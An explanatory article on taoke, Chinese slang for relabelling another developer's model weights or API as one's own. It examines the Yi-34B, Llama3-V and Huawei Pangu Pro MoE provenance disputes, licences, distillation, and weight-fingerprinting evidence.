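# Shell models (taoke): relabelled open weights and disputes over where a model came from

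## What does taoke mean, and what can one model take from another?

Taoke (套壳, literally "putting on a shell") is a Chinese term for presenting an AI model or product as one's own when it is built on someone else's weights or API. Weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that a language model learns in training. A model is "open-weight" if its developer lets anyone download its weights. An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send text to another company's model and get the answer back.

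Three disputes have made the word taoke familiar outside China. They concern Yi-34B, which the Chinese start-up 01.AI released in 2023; Llama3-V, which a Stanford team withdrew with an apology in 2024; and Pangu Pro MoE, a 2025 model that Huawei denies having built from a competitor's. The word covers very different acts, and much of the argument in such disputes is about which one took place.

### How the word came to be used of language models

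Imitations of ChatGPT reached Chinese social media within months of its launch in November 2022. Sixth Tone's *In China, Copycats are Trying to Cash in on ChatGPT Hype* (2023) counted over a dozen accounts offering chatbot services that February, some free and others charging up to 999 yuan ($147) a year. A service like this doesn't need its own model. In the simplest form of taoke, a short program passes each question to OpenAI's API and shows the reply under a new name and logo.

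By May 2023 Chinese developers were applying the word taoke to a large company's flagship model. In *科大讯飞的星火,貌似用的是微软的 API*, a post on the developer forum V2EX, charlieethan (2023) suggested that Spark, a new model from the speech-technology firm iFlytek, used a Microsoft API. One user replied that, as a rule of thumb, a chatbot that could write code was basically a ChatGPT taoke, since only OpenAI could openly train on the code stored on GitHub. Another doubted that a company would hold a launch event for somebody else's API. Nobody in the thread had any technical evidence beyond the chatbot's own answers.

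Open-weight models gave the word a second meaning. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), many Chinese labs at first built on Meta's open-weight Llama model and its architecture, so a "shell" could now be downloaded weights under a new name. There was no agreed line between building on a model and copying it, and TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model*, which covered Llama3-V, noted that "copycatting" had no clear definition for large models.

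The term has since come to be used more broadly. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) applies taoke to API resellers who charge for an expensive model and quietly route customers to a cheaper one. The Chinese press also now often applies the word to foreign companies. In September 2026, Beijing News reporter 罗 (2026), in *号称“欧洲顶尖”的AI模型，被曝基于智谱GLM5.2“套壳*, described a taoke controversy around the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, which was accused of basing its new flagship model on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu.

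The word is an accusation there, as it was on V2EX. Eleven days earlier, *中国模型，全球底座* ("Chinese models, the world's base", 2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), had taken a much more relaxed view. It begins by saying that taoke of Chinese models is no longer news, then goes through projects from Saudi Arabia to South Korea and treats most of them as a sign that Chinese open models are winning. It lists borrowed designs together with borrowed weights, so its list is longer than a strict count would be.

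### What can be taken

Suppose one firm publishes an open-weight model called Alder, and a second firm later launches a model called Birch. The second firm could have taken several things from Alder to make Birch.

The least of these is the architecture, which is the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect, without the learned numbers. It is set out in a short configuration file. Birch's engineers could copy Alder's file, fill the network with random numbers and train it from scratch, and Birch would then share no learned numbers with Alder. Nearly all developers do something similar. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, argues that all modern language models are built from the same algorithmic parts, and that Meta did not invent the features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original Transformer design of 2017. Using a published design generally requires no licence, though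 it is polite to cite the source. A reused design is easy to spot from the configuration file and the tensor names, which are the labels under which a model's files store each block of weights. Hours after the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026, developers saw that its configuration file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3", the name of a Chinese lab's model. On its own, such an entry shows which design a model uses, but not where its weights came from.

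Code is the software that trains or runs the network. Labs copy it freely, and open licences allow this, mostly on condition that copyright notices stay in place. Those notices are usually how copied code is recognised. 虎嗅网 reports that parts of the start-up Upstage's entry in South Korea's national model competition still carried Zhipu's copyright marks. The marks are good evidence of copied code but little evidence of where the weights came from.

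Birch might also use Alder's tokenizer, which cuts text into the units (tokens) a model reads, using a fixed, numbered list of words and word fragments. A developer can borrow a tokenizer and train everything else from scratch. But someone who starts from Alder's weights has a strong reason to keep its tokenizer, because the first block of those weights holds one row of numbers for each token on the list, and with a new list the rows would no longer match the tokens. An identical list is therefore a reason to investigate whether Birch started from Alder's weights.

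The weights are the expensive part. 虎嗅网 puts the data-centre bill alone for training a large model from scratch at tens of millions of dollars, while ready-made tools can adapt an existing one with a single command. If Birch's training started from Alder's weights, the relation between the two models is one of derivation. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, list the main routes:

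- Fine-tuning trains the model further on a comparatively small set of examples, or by rewarding good answers, to change how it behaves.
- Continued pretraining feeds it more general text, sometimes trillions of tokens.
- Pruning removes parts of the network to get a smaller model.
- Upcycling goes the other way and uses the weights of a smaller model as the starting point for a larger one, usually a mixture of experts.

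A mixture of experts (MoE) is a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, whereas a dense model uses all its weights for every token. MiniMax M3, an open Chinese MoE, has 428 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Engineers would typically upcycle a dense Alder by copying some of its sub-networks several times to serve as experts, adding a small router that chooses among them, and training the whole model until the copies differ from one another.

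All these routes are common, and they leave a trace in the values of the weights. Renaming the tensors does not change those values. Further training does, but the weights tend to stay similar to the originals, and Zhang and Goldstein still find strong matches after training on trillions of additional tokens.

Licences matter most when a developer reuses weights. The MIT licence, among the most permissive, allows anyone to use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright and licence text with it. Apache 2.0 also requires developers to mark changed files and pass on any attribution notice. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires products to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3" and the names of derived models to begin with "Llama 3", and the very largest companies need separate permission. One release can also carry several sets of terms. 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the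 Chinese firm Han Kun, found in their note *生成式人工智能* that the first LLaMA's running code was under the GPL, an open-source licence, while its weights were under a custom agreement that barred commercial use.

It is unclear whether copyright supports such terms, because copyright protects human expression and an automatic process produces the weights. When LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023 and a developer posted a tool for downloading them, Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice. The developer replied in a counter-notice that Meta had no copyright in the weights because they reflected no human selection or arrangement. 段 and colleagues found no clear answer in the law at that time and advised companies to be careful.

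Birch could also learn from Alder's outputs, without using its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a teacher model's answers and trains a student model to reproduce them. The practice is widespread, but developers' terms vary. DeepSeek allows it, Llama 3's licence forbids using the model's outputs to improve models outside the Llama 3 family, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models. Distillation can be detected only through behaviour, such as phrasing or mistakes that the two models share. These similarities are hard to interpret, because models with separate origins often give nearly identical answers. Zhang and Goldstein therefore distinguish similar outputs from related weights, and do not count two models as related merely because they learned from the same data.

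A model can start from one lab's weights and be trained on the outputs of another lab's model. The Indian model Alpie, which the local press called India's DeepSeek, is built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. As that name indicates, the weights started out as those of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and were then trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1. This contradicts 虎嗅网's conclusion that Alpie is simply DeepSeek R1.

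Finally, Birch may be a product that calls Alder through an API, with no model of its own. Many ordinary applications work this way, under a contract with the provider. Outsiders have no weights to inspect and must rely on slips, such as a model identifier left in a server's response. 杨 describes FlashProve, a cryptographic system for detecting swapped models that Anthropic published in November 2026. A provider registers a unique code for its weights before launch, and each answer comes with a proof that those exact weights produced it. A home computer can check the proof in 17 seconds. Any change to the weights breaks the match, so the system can expose a substitution but cannot show that Birch descends from Alder.

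### Why a model's own answer is weak evidence

The V2EX thread began with a conversation in which Spark, asked in English which company had developed it, answered that Microsoft had. Screenshots like this are still the most popular proof of taoke, but the replies to charlieethan already contained most of the reasons to distrust them. Several people asked Spark similar questions and were told that iFlytek had developed it. One got an answer that mentioned Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but only after mentioning Azure in the question. Another posted an instruction telling Spark to play the part of ChatGPT, and a cropped screenshot would not show such an instruction.

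A language model has no access to a record of how it was made. It produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, and since late 2022 the web has filled up with conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT. Any lab that trains on recent web pages trains on those conversations too. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek V3 was introducing itself as ChatGPT, specifically the 2023 version of GPT-4. Danshyna (2024), in *A new Chinese AI model calls itself ChatGPT*, repeats a similar explanation from the news site TechCrunch, that such systems learn patterns from billions of examples. Distilling a model from ChatGPT's answers would have the same effect, as would simply calling ChatGPT's API, so the introduction alone doesn't show which of the three explanations is right.

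The test also fails in the other direction. A shell product's operator can put a hidden instruction before every conversation telling the model to call itself Birch, and the model usually does.

### Reused, allowed, disclosed

The word taoke conflates three questions: whether a developer reused something, whether the owner's terms allowed it, and whether the developer disclosed it. The answers can differ. Singapore's national AI programme trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on more than 100 billion further tokens of Southeast Asian text and called the result Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. An open licence allowed this reuse, and the programme disclosed it in the name. The Saudi company HUMAIN launched its M3 model in September 2026 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that its two headline sizes exactly matched those of MiniMax M3, and the man who had announced the model then confirmed that it was a further-trained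 version of MiniMax M3, which HUMAIN had not disclosed at launch.

DeepSeek's MIT licence allowed Rakuten to reuse the model on the sole condition that it keep the licence notice. 虎嗅网 reports that Rakuten's first upload replaced DeepSeek's licence file with an Apache 2.0 licence of Rakuten's own. Rakuten added a file crediting DeepSeek after developers complained. Zhang (2025) writes in a report on the Pangu dispute that making a model open does not waive the rights in it.

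A firm can also get into trouble by claiming too close a link to the original. China's market regulator publicised one such case in February 2026, translated in National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026). A Shanghai company ran a paid WeChat account named "ChatGPT Online", which did call OpenAI's API. The regulator fined the company 62,692.70 yuan because the account nearly copied the original logo and described itself as the "Chinese version of ChatGPT", which could lead customers to take it for OpenAI's own product. The decision did not treat calling the API as an offence.

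The best-documented recent case involves Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool. In March 2026 it released a coding model named Composer 2. Cursor had commercial reasons to want its own model, because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* points out. The launch post did not mention any outside base model. A developer then found an identifier in the API's responses, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight MoE model from the Beijing lab Moonshot AI.

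Both firms confirmed the link within days. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson qualifies this by saying that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot's Kimi account, in a post reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), congratulated Cursor and described continued pretraining and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5. The post said that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that the co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the failure to disclose the Kimi base and promised clearer statements about the origin of future models.

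Cursor did reuse Kimi's weights, Moonshot says Cursor had permission, and the announcement left this out. Robinson's figure measures how much work Cursor added. It doesn't affect whether the model derives from Kimi, because any model trained from Kimi's weights does, however long the later training lasts. Cursor kept the same base for its next model, Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

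## What did Yi-34B and Llama3-V copy?

Yi-34B copied a published design, and nobody in the dispute showed that it contained any of Meta's weights. Llama3-V very probably contained another model's weights, although its authors admitted only that the two architectures were very similar.

### Yi-34B and the renamed tensors

01.AI, a start-up founded by the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee, released Yi-34B in early November 2023. Within days Eric Hartford (ehartford), a researcher at the American firm Convai, opened a discussion about it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hartford thanked the team for an excellent model and pointed out that it used exactly Llama's architecture, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors, from "input_layernorm" to "ln1" and from "post_attention_layernorm" to "ln2". Hartford asked 01.AI to restore Llama's names because many tools depended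 on them, and did not accuse anyone of theft.

The two tensors hold scaling factors that keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Each of Yi-34B's 60 layers has its own pair, so 120 tensors had unfamiliar names. A program written for Llama looks up each tensor by name and fails when it can't find one. The fix is trivial. One participant got Yi running in a tool for Llama models by adding a rule that translated the two names. Another user, chargoddard, uploaded *Yi-34B-Llama*, a copy with the tensors renamed, which loads with the standard Llama code.

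These repairs worked, which is good evidence of a shared architecture. But they would have worked just as well if Yi's tensors had contained random numbers, so their success is no evidence about where the weights came from.

Richard Lin, 01.AI's open-source director, accepted the point on 14 November. Lin wrote that the team had renamed parts of the code during training experiments and forgotten to change them back. Lin apologised for the confusion and promised to restore Llama's names. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* reported a slightly different account from the company, which said it had changed the names to "fully test" the model and had not meant to mask its source. Outsiders can't check either explanation, but the renaming would have been a poor disguise, since Yi kept Llama's names for seven of the nine named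 tensors in each layer.

A milder criticism, that 01.AI had not credited Llama, holds up better. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023) makes this criticism in the rest of its headline. The company first told Chinese outlets that its design followed the proven structure of GPT. An AI entrepreneur from Hangzhou told the South China Morning Post that developers should follow the community's conventions on giving credit, much as researchers cite papers.

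### Could the weights have come from Llama 2?

01.AI's technical report, *Yi* (2024), describes the models as "pretrained from scratch" on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. It also acknowledges that their code is based on LLaMA's implementation. The pretraining claim is the company's own, but the models' dimensions offer a partial check. The table compares the report's figures with those in Llama 2's configuration files. Width is how many numbers represent each token as it passes through the layers. Key-value heads are parallel parts of the attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens.

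| Model | Layers | Width | Key-value heads | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 60 | 7,168 | 8 | 64,000 |
| Yi-6B | 32 | 4,096 | 4 | 64,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 32,000 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 40 | 32,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 8 | 32,000 |

Yi-34B can't be a relabelled Llama 2. No Llama 2 model has the same number of layers or the same width. Llama 2 70B, for example, has rows of 8,192 numbers, which don't fit where Yi-34B expects 7,168. To make Yi-34B from a Llama 2 model, 01.AI would have had to shrink or enlarge nearly every block of weights and then retrain the model. According to the report, 01.AI chose the unusual size because a model of 34 billion weights, once compressed, fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

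The smaller Yi-6B is a less clear case. It has the same number of layers and the same width as Llama 2 7B, so many of its blocks have the same shape and an engineer could have copied them from Llama. The blocks for the key-value heads and the vocabulary would not have fitted, but an engineer can merge heads by averaging them and train new rows for a new list of tokens. The dimensions therefore rule out a straight copy for both Yi-6B and Yi-34B, but not every form of derivation. The new vocabulary makes derivation less likely, since a borrower would normally keep the old one. A firmer answer requires comparing the values of the weights.

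### The argument over Meta's licence

Hartford's request started a second argument in the thread, about whether restoring Llama's names would put Yi under Meta's licence. A user called JosephusCheung thought it would. The Llama 2 licence covers the code that runs the model as well as the trained weights, and it forbids using either to improve any language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. If Yi took on Llama's format, people would run it with Llama's code. On this reading, 01.AI would either be in breach or have to declare Yi a derivative of Llama. A derivative would need Meta's permission for commercial use above 700 million monthly users, and 01.AI could no longer claim, as it did in its own licence, to be the sole owner of the Yi models.

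Hartford replied that the licence covered Llama's trained weights and not an architecture that Meta had openly published. Hartford also said that many applications copy the format of OpenAI's API without coming under OpenAI's terms. The licence's wording supported JosephusCheung, since the definition does mention code, but the argument failed because Meta's licence did not apply to the code in question. Someone replying for Hugging Face said that the licence did not cover the code in transformers, its software library, and that the company had made sure of this when it adapted Llama for the library. Renaming two layers to suit that library therefore could not bring Yi under the licence.

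That answer settles ehartford's question about the names, but it doesn't cover the code 01.AI used in-house. *Yi* describes the models' code as based on LLaMA's implementation without specifying whether this means Meta's files or Hugging Face's. If 01.AI adapted Meta's files, it may have had obligations to Meta for the code, but Yi's weights still would not be a derivative of Llama's.

One participant reported that the Chinese media had spent the week accusing 01.AI of renaming two tensors to escape Meta's licence. This makes little sense as a strategy, because new names would not change whether the licence covered the design.

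### How a shared design became "built on Llama"

The South China Morning Post described Yi in its headline as a model "built on Meta Platforms' Llama system". Most readers would take that to mean 01.AI had started with Meta's model and adapted it. In the same article, Hartford explained that models "may have the same architecture" while the data behind them is completely different. The headline was also wrong about the renaming, because 01.AI had renamed tensors, not the model.

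The New York Times took the claim further in February 2024, in an article arguing that China's AI industry depended on American technology. It reported that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama, which is fair if "technology" means the design. But it also said 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by "training its system with new data", which describes continued pretraining of Llama's weights. The evidence for this was the Hugging Face thread, where nobody had shown that 01.AI had started from those weights.

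EleutherAI published a rebuttal that called the article a misreading of a routine compatibility request. The group had run into the same naming problem with many of its own early models. It also identified who had invented Llama 2's changes to the original Transformer. Google researchers devised the activation function and grouped-query attention, which reduces the number of key-value heads, and a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, devised the method for tracking word positions. Meta had not released its training data or the software it used to train Llama from scratch, so 01.AI had to assemble its own.

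The rebuttal shows convincingly that the thread did not support the newspaper's claim. But EleutherAI did not compare the two models' weights, and it relied on 01.AI's own description of its data and training.

### Llama3-V: a $500 model with a familiar design

On 29 May 2024 Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, computer science undergraduates at Stanford, and Mustafa Aljadery, who had studied at the University of Southern California, announced Llama3-V. This multimodal model could answer questions about images as well as text. They claimed that anyone could train it for under $500 and that it performed about as well as GPT-4V, OpenAI's much larger commercial model, and the announcement spread quickly.

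Readers soon noticed that Llama3-V resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Beijing start-up ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University, who publish together as OpenBMB. OpenBMB had made its model by joining an existing image-reading network to Meta's Llama 3 and training the combination further. It credited Llama 3 in the name, although Meta's licence asks for "Llama 3" to come first. Any two models built on Llama 3 will have much in common, so evidence of copying had to concern the parts that ModelBest had added.

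A user called pzc163 collected much of that evidence in a complaint posted on GitHub and Hugging Face, accusing the Llama3-V project of "stealing a lot of academic work". *Did Stanford’s Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, a summary by Java Tech Enthusiast, reports that the files defining the two models matched line by line except for variable names, and that the configuration files had the same structure with minor changes. Llama3-V ran unmodified on ModelBest's code, and ModelBest's weights ran on Llama3-V's code after someone renamed the variables to match.

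As with Yi, this shows a shared architecture but does not establish where the weights came from. It is more damaging here because ModelBest's way of handling images was not an industry standard, and because the Llama3-V team had presented the work as new. Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model* gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and concludes that reusing the code would have been legal with proper attribution.

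The tokenizer is somewhat stronger evidence. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that Llama3-V's tokenizer included new special symbols that ModelBest had defined for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Such symbols mark, for example, where an image begins, and two teams working separately would be unlikely to choose the same set. The shared symbols show that the Llama3-V team used ModelBest's files, though not necessarily its weights.

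### The bamboo-slip test

ModelBest then tested whether Llama3-V could read an ancient script that only ModelBest's own model should have been able to read. The script, which few people today can read, is written in ink on bamboo strips from China's Warring States period (475–221 BC), held by Tsinghua University. (Some newspapers called it oracle-bone script, which is centuries older and was carved into bone and turtle shell.) The team had spent months scanning the strips and labelling the characters one at a time, and had trained MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 on the result. On 2 June the company confirmed that Llama3-V could read the characters too. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and ModelBest's chief scientist, told TMTPost that the team had never made the data public and that even the examples of errors were the same.

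According to a summary by Java Tech Enthusiast, which lists the GitHub complaint among its references, Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 gave the same answer on 87% of 1,000 images of characters, a far higher rate than any other pair of models tested. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 got 194 wrong, including 182 images that both got wrong.

If the two models had made their mistakes independently, they would have failed together on about 46 of the 1,000 images (23.6% of 19.4%). Some characters are harder than others, which would push that number up, but they failed together on 182 of the 194 images that ModelBest's own model got wrong. At least one model therefore failed on 248 images, and both were right on the other 752. Since they agreed on about 870, they must have picked the same wrong character roughly 118 times. Llama3-V failed on almost every image its counterpart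 did and 54 more, as one would expect from a slightly damaged copy.

Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than a shared skill is, because a team can acquire a skill in many ways. Another team could in principle have photographed the same strips, consulted its own experts and trained a model to read them. The correct reading of a character is the same whoever labels it, so two good models ought to agree on it. Wrong readings depend on accidents, such as a mislabelled scan, a character with too few examples or the random order of training, and a second team would have had different accidents. When the training data is also private, the two teams can't have learned from the same public source, which is the usual innocent explanation.

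ModelBest had thus unintentionally given its model a fingerprint, a measurable trait that can be used to recognise a copy. The check needs only a model's answers, so it is useful when a product's weights are hidden. However, it relies on ModelBest's word that the data never left the company. It also cannot distinguish copied weights from distillation, because a student model trained on MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5's readings of the strips would also have learned its mistakes.

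### How close were the weights?

Evidence about the weights would rule out distillation. *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, by IT Services Circle, reports that someone subtracted one model's weights from the other's and found that the differences followed a bell curve centred almost on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. Separate training runs do not produce billions of weights that match this closely. The article suggests that Llama3-V might be ModelBest's model with a little random noise added. This fits the experiment in Java Tech Enthusiast's summary, in which adding slight noise to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

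If the measurement is right, it is the strongest evidence in the case and makes derivation very hard to deny. It is less clear whether the differences came from deliberate noise or from a short round of further training. Training tends to change some parts of a network more than others, and a single figure for the whole model hides that. Both this measurement and the character test numbers come from second-hand summaries, and outsiders had little chance to repeat them after Llama3-V was withdrawn.

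### The defence and the apology

Aljadery's first defence was that the work predated MiniCPM's public release and had reused only a tokenizer from an earlier ModelBest project. But the tokenizer in Llama3-V matched the one from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which differs from the earlier version in size and content, so the team must have had material from the model it claimed to predate. That model was also public by 23 May, six days before the Llama3-V announcement, according to a copy of ModelBest's news log on Ecosyste.ms' *MiniCPM-V 2.6*.

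The team first hid the model on Hugging Face, saying it needed to fix a problem with running the model. On 2 June Sharma and Garg conceded that "our architecture is very similar" to ModelBest's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. They said they had taken the original model down, and the next day they apologised on X. They explained that Aljadery had written all the code, while they had helped promote it without knowing of the earlier work, and they took responsibility for not checking that it was original.

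Sharma and Garg admitted to a similar architecture and a failure to check, but they did not say that Llama3-V contained ModelBest's weights. Many reports nevertheless described their statement as an admission of plagiarism. They may not have known whether the weights were copied. According to Yicai's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*, Sharma said the two had asked Aljadery for the training code as proof of originality and had heard nothing back. Records of a real training run would have been the obvious rebuttal. Aljadery gave no public explanation, and China Daily (2024) found that his X account had become private and his website had disappeared.

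ModelBest did not pursue the matter. Its chief executive, Li Dahai, said that the team wanted its work to be noticed, "but not in this manner", and Liu said that two of the three were undergraduates with a long way to go. Three weeks later, the company's chief technology officer, Zeng Guoyang, called the incident a rather bad case of taoke in an interview with Yang, Hu and Wang, *98年“AI天才”、面壁智能CTO曾国洋*. Zeng said it had ended with an emailed apology and the deletion of the code and the product.

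Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote that he knew nothing about the project, which seemed to be the work of "a few undergrads". He praised the Tsinghua group's open-source research and added that "fake it before you make it" was "an ignoble product of Silicon Valley". His statement gives little support to the idea that Stanford itself produced the model. Chinese state media nonetheless used the episode to disparage American research culture, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024).

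## Was Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE built from Qwen?

Huawei says it trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch. In July 2025 an unidentified group calling itself HonestAGI argued that the model started from the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, a dense open-weight model from Alibaba. The group's measurements are a good reason to suspect derivation but don't prove it, because HonestAGI never established how often unrelated models score equally high. Two days later an anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu backed the accusation but offered no documents.

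### What Huawei released

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released a dense model with 7 billion weights, the much larger Pangu Pro MoE, and software for running such models on Ascend, its own line of AI chips, according to TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*. People are interested in how Huawei trained Pangu Pro MoE largely because of these chips. US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and Huawei wants to show that Ascend can take their place, as The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* points out. Training a strong model from scratch on Ascend would be good evidence that it can, and much stronger evidence than adapting a model that Alibaba had already trained.

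Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 72 billion weights, of which it uses 16 billion for each token. Every layer has 64 experts in eight groups, and the router picks exactly one expert from each group. Four further experts process every token. In an ordinary MoE, the router may pick any eight experts, so one chip can have several of them while another has none. Huawei puts each group on its own chip, so all the chips do the same amount of work. HonestAGI did not claim that this grouping came from Qwen.

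The engineers write that they pretrained the model on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips, in stages of 9.6 trillion, 3 trillion and 0.4 trillion. The model card, ascend-tribe's *盘古 Pro MoE*, gives 15 trillion instead. (ascend-tribe is the account under which Huawei published the model.)

### The same shape as Qwen2.5-14B

The table compares the dimensions in Huawei's report with those in Qwen2.5-14B's configuration file. Query heads are the counterparts of key-value heads in the attention mechanism. The other main part of each layer is the feed-forward block, which an MoE replaces with experts.

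| | Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 48 |
| Width | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Query heads | 40 | 40 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 8 |
| Feed-forward blocks per layer | 68, each 1,344 wide | 1, 13,824 wide |
| Vocabulary | 153,376 | 152,064 |

Yi-34B's dimensions ruled out a relabelled Llama 2, but Pangu's attention matrices have exactly the same shapes as Qwen's, so an engineer could have copied them all unchanged. The feed-forward blocks would have been harder to reuse, because each of Pangu's experts is 1,344 units wide, about a tenth of the width of Qwen's single block (13,824). The engineer would have had to cut Qwen's block into pieces, and it doesn't divide evenly into pieces of that width. Pangu's new vocabulary would also have needed new rows of weights for any tokens that Qwen lacked.

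Huawei's engineers say they chose the model's shape by simulating how fast various designs would run on two Ascend products. They tried 40 to 64 layers, widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and 32 to 64 query heads, and picked the design that performed best. Most of the overlap with Qwen2.5-14B is unremarkable, because Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5-32B has the same width and numbers of heads, though it has 64 layers. As with Yi, a shared design would not show where the weights came from.

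### How the standard-deviation fingerprint works

HonestAGI therefore looked at the weights. On 4 July it posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper sets out a simple way to compare two models.

Each layer's attention mechanism has four main matrices. The query and key matrices (Q and K) determine how strongly each token draws on the others, the value matrix (V) determines what information passes between them, and the output matrix (O) converts the result back to the layer's width. The method has four steps:

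1. Take all the numbers in one matrix, such as the Q matrix of layer 1, and calculate their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Do the same in every layer. For a model with 48 layers this gives 48 spreads for Q, and likewise for K, V and O.
2. Normalise each sequence by subtracting its average and dividing by its own standard deviation, so that only the shape of the curve across the layers remains.
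3. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curve to the length of the other by linear interpolation. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B have equal depth, so they don't need this step.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two curves. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means that they have no linear relation.

Suppose two small models have four layers each. The spreads of their Q matrices are 0.020, 0.024, 0.028 and 0.032 in the first model, and 0.040, 0.050, 0.054 and 0.064 in the second. After normalisation, the first sequence becomes −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the second becomes −1.40, −0.23, 0.23 and 1.40. Multiplying the two sequences layer by layer and averaging the products gives a correlation of 0.988.

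The second model's spreads are about twice as large as the first's, but this has almost no effect on the score. Rescaling a copy's matrices would therefore do little to hide it. Shuffling the numbers within a matrix wouldn't help either, since a standard deviation doesn't depend on their order.

The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that any two steadily rising curves score high. The two models score high because their spreads both grow from one layer to the next, though nothing in the example suggests that the models are related. Over 48 layers, a straight line and a curve that grows with the square of the depth correlate at about 0.97. A high score is therefore informative only if unrelated models usually have curves of different shapes.

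The method also discards nearly all the information in the weights. A single Q matrix in Pangu Pro MoE holds 26 million numbers, and the fingerprint reduces them to one, their spread. Across all the model's attention matrices, it reduces about 3 billion weights to 192 spreads.

### What HonestAGI found

Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. When Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models with one another, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9.

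They then checked the method on models whose ancestry is public. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and the two models' curves were almost identical. Two reasoning models that other developers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B also kept its curves. The most relevant test case was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling the small dense model Qwen-1.8B. The curves stayed similar despite the change from dense to MoE, the same change HonestAGI suspected in Pangu's case.

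The feed-forward blocks pointed the same way. Pangu's curves closely followed those of Qwen2.5-14B, while another MoE from Alibaba, Qwen2-57B-A14B, had clearly different ones.

HonestAGI later added more comparisons to the repository for *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. One concerned the QKV biases, numbers that a layer adds after multiplying by its Q, K and V matrices. Alibaba used them in every Qwen generation up to 2.5, but Qwen3 and most other open models don't have them. Pangu Pro MoE does, and in both models their spread spikes in the early layers and then settles down. The matching spike is more interesting than the presence of the biases, because anyone can copy an architecture, whereas the bias values are learned in training.

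The group found similar curves in the attention layer norms, the scaling factors that 01.AI had renamed in Yi. It also ran the models on about 8 million tokens from a public collection of text and measured the size of the numbers passing through each layer, and Pangu again resembled Qwen. This last test is the weakest of the additions, because HonestAGI itself noted that these numbers commonly grow with depth in models of this type, and two rising curves will correlate even if the models are unrelated.

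### How strong is the evidence?

The checks on known relatives suggest that the method can recognise a derived model, but HonestAGI didn't report how often it would wrongly flag an independent one. The study's twelve models make 66 pairs, many of them within the Qwen family. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B have the same depth and width, and no other model in the study matches them on both. Yoon and colleagues write that the curves seem to reflect a model's architecture as well as its training, so they needed at least one independently trained model of the same shape to separate the two effects.

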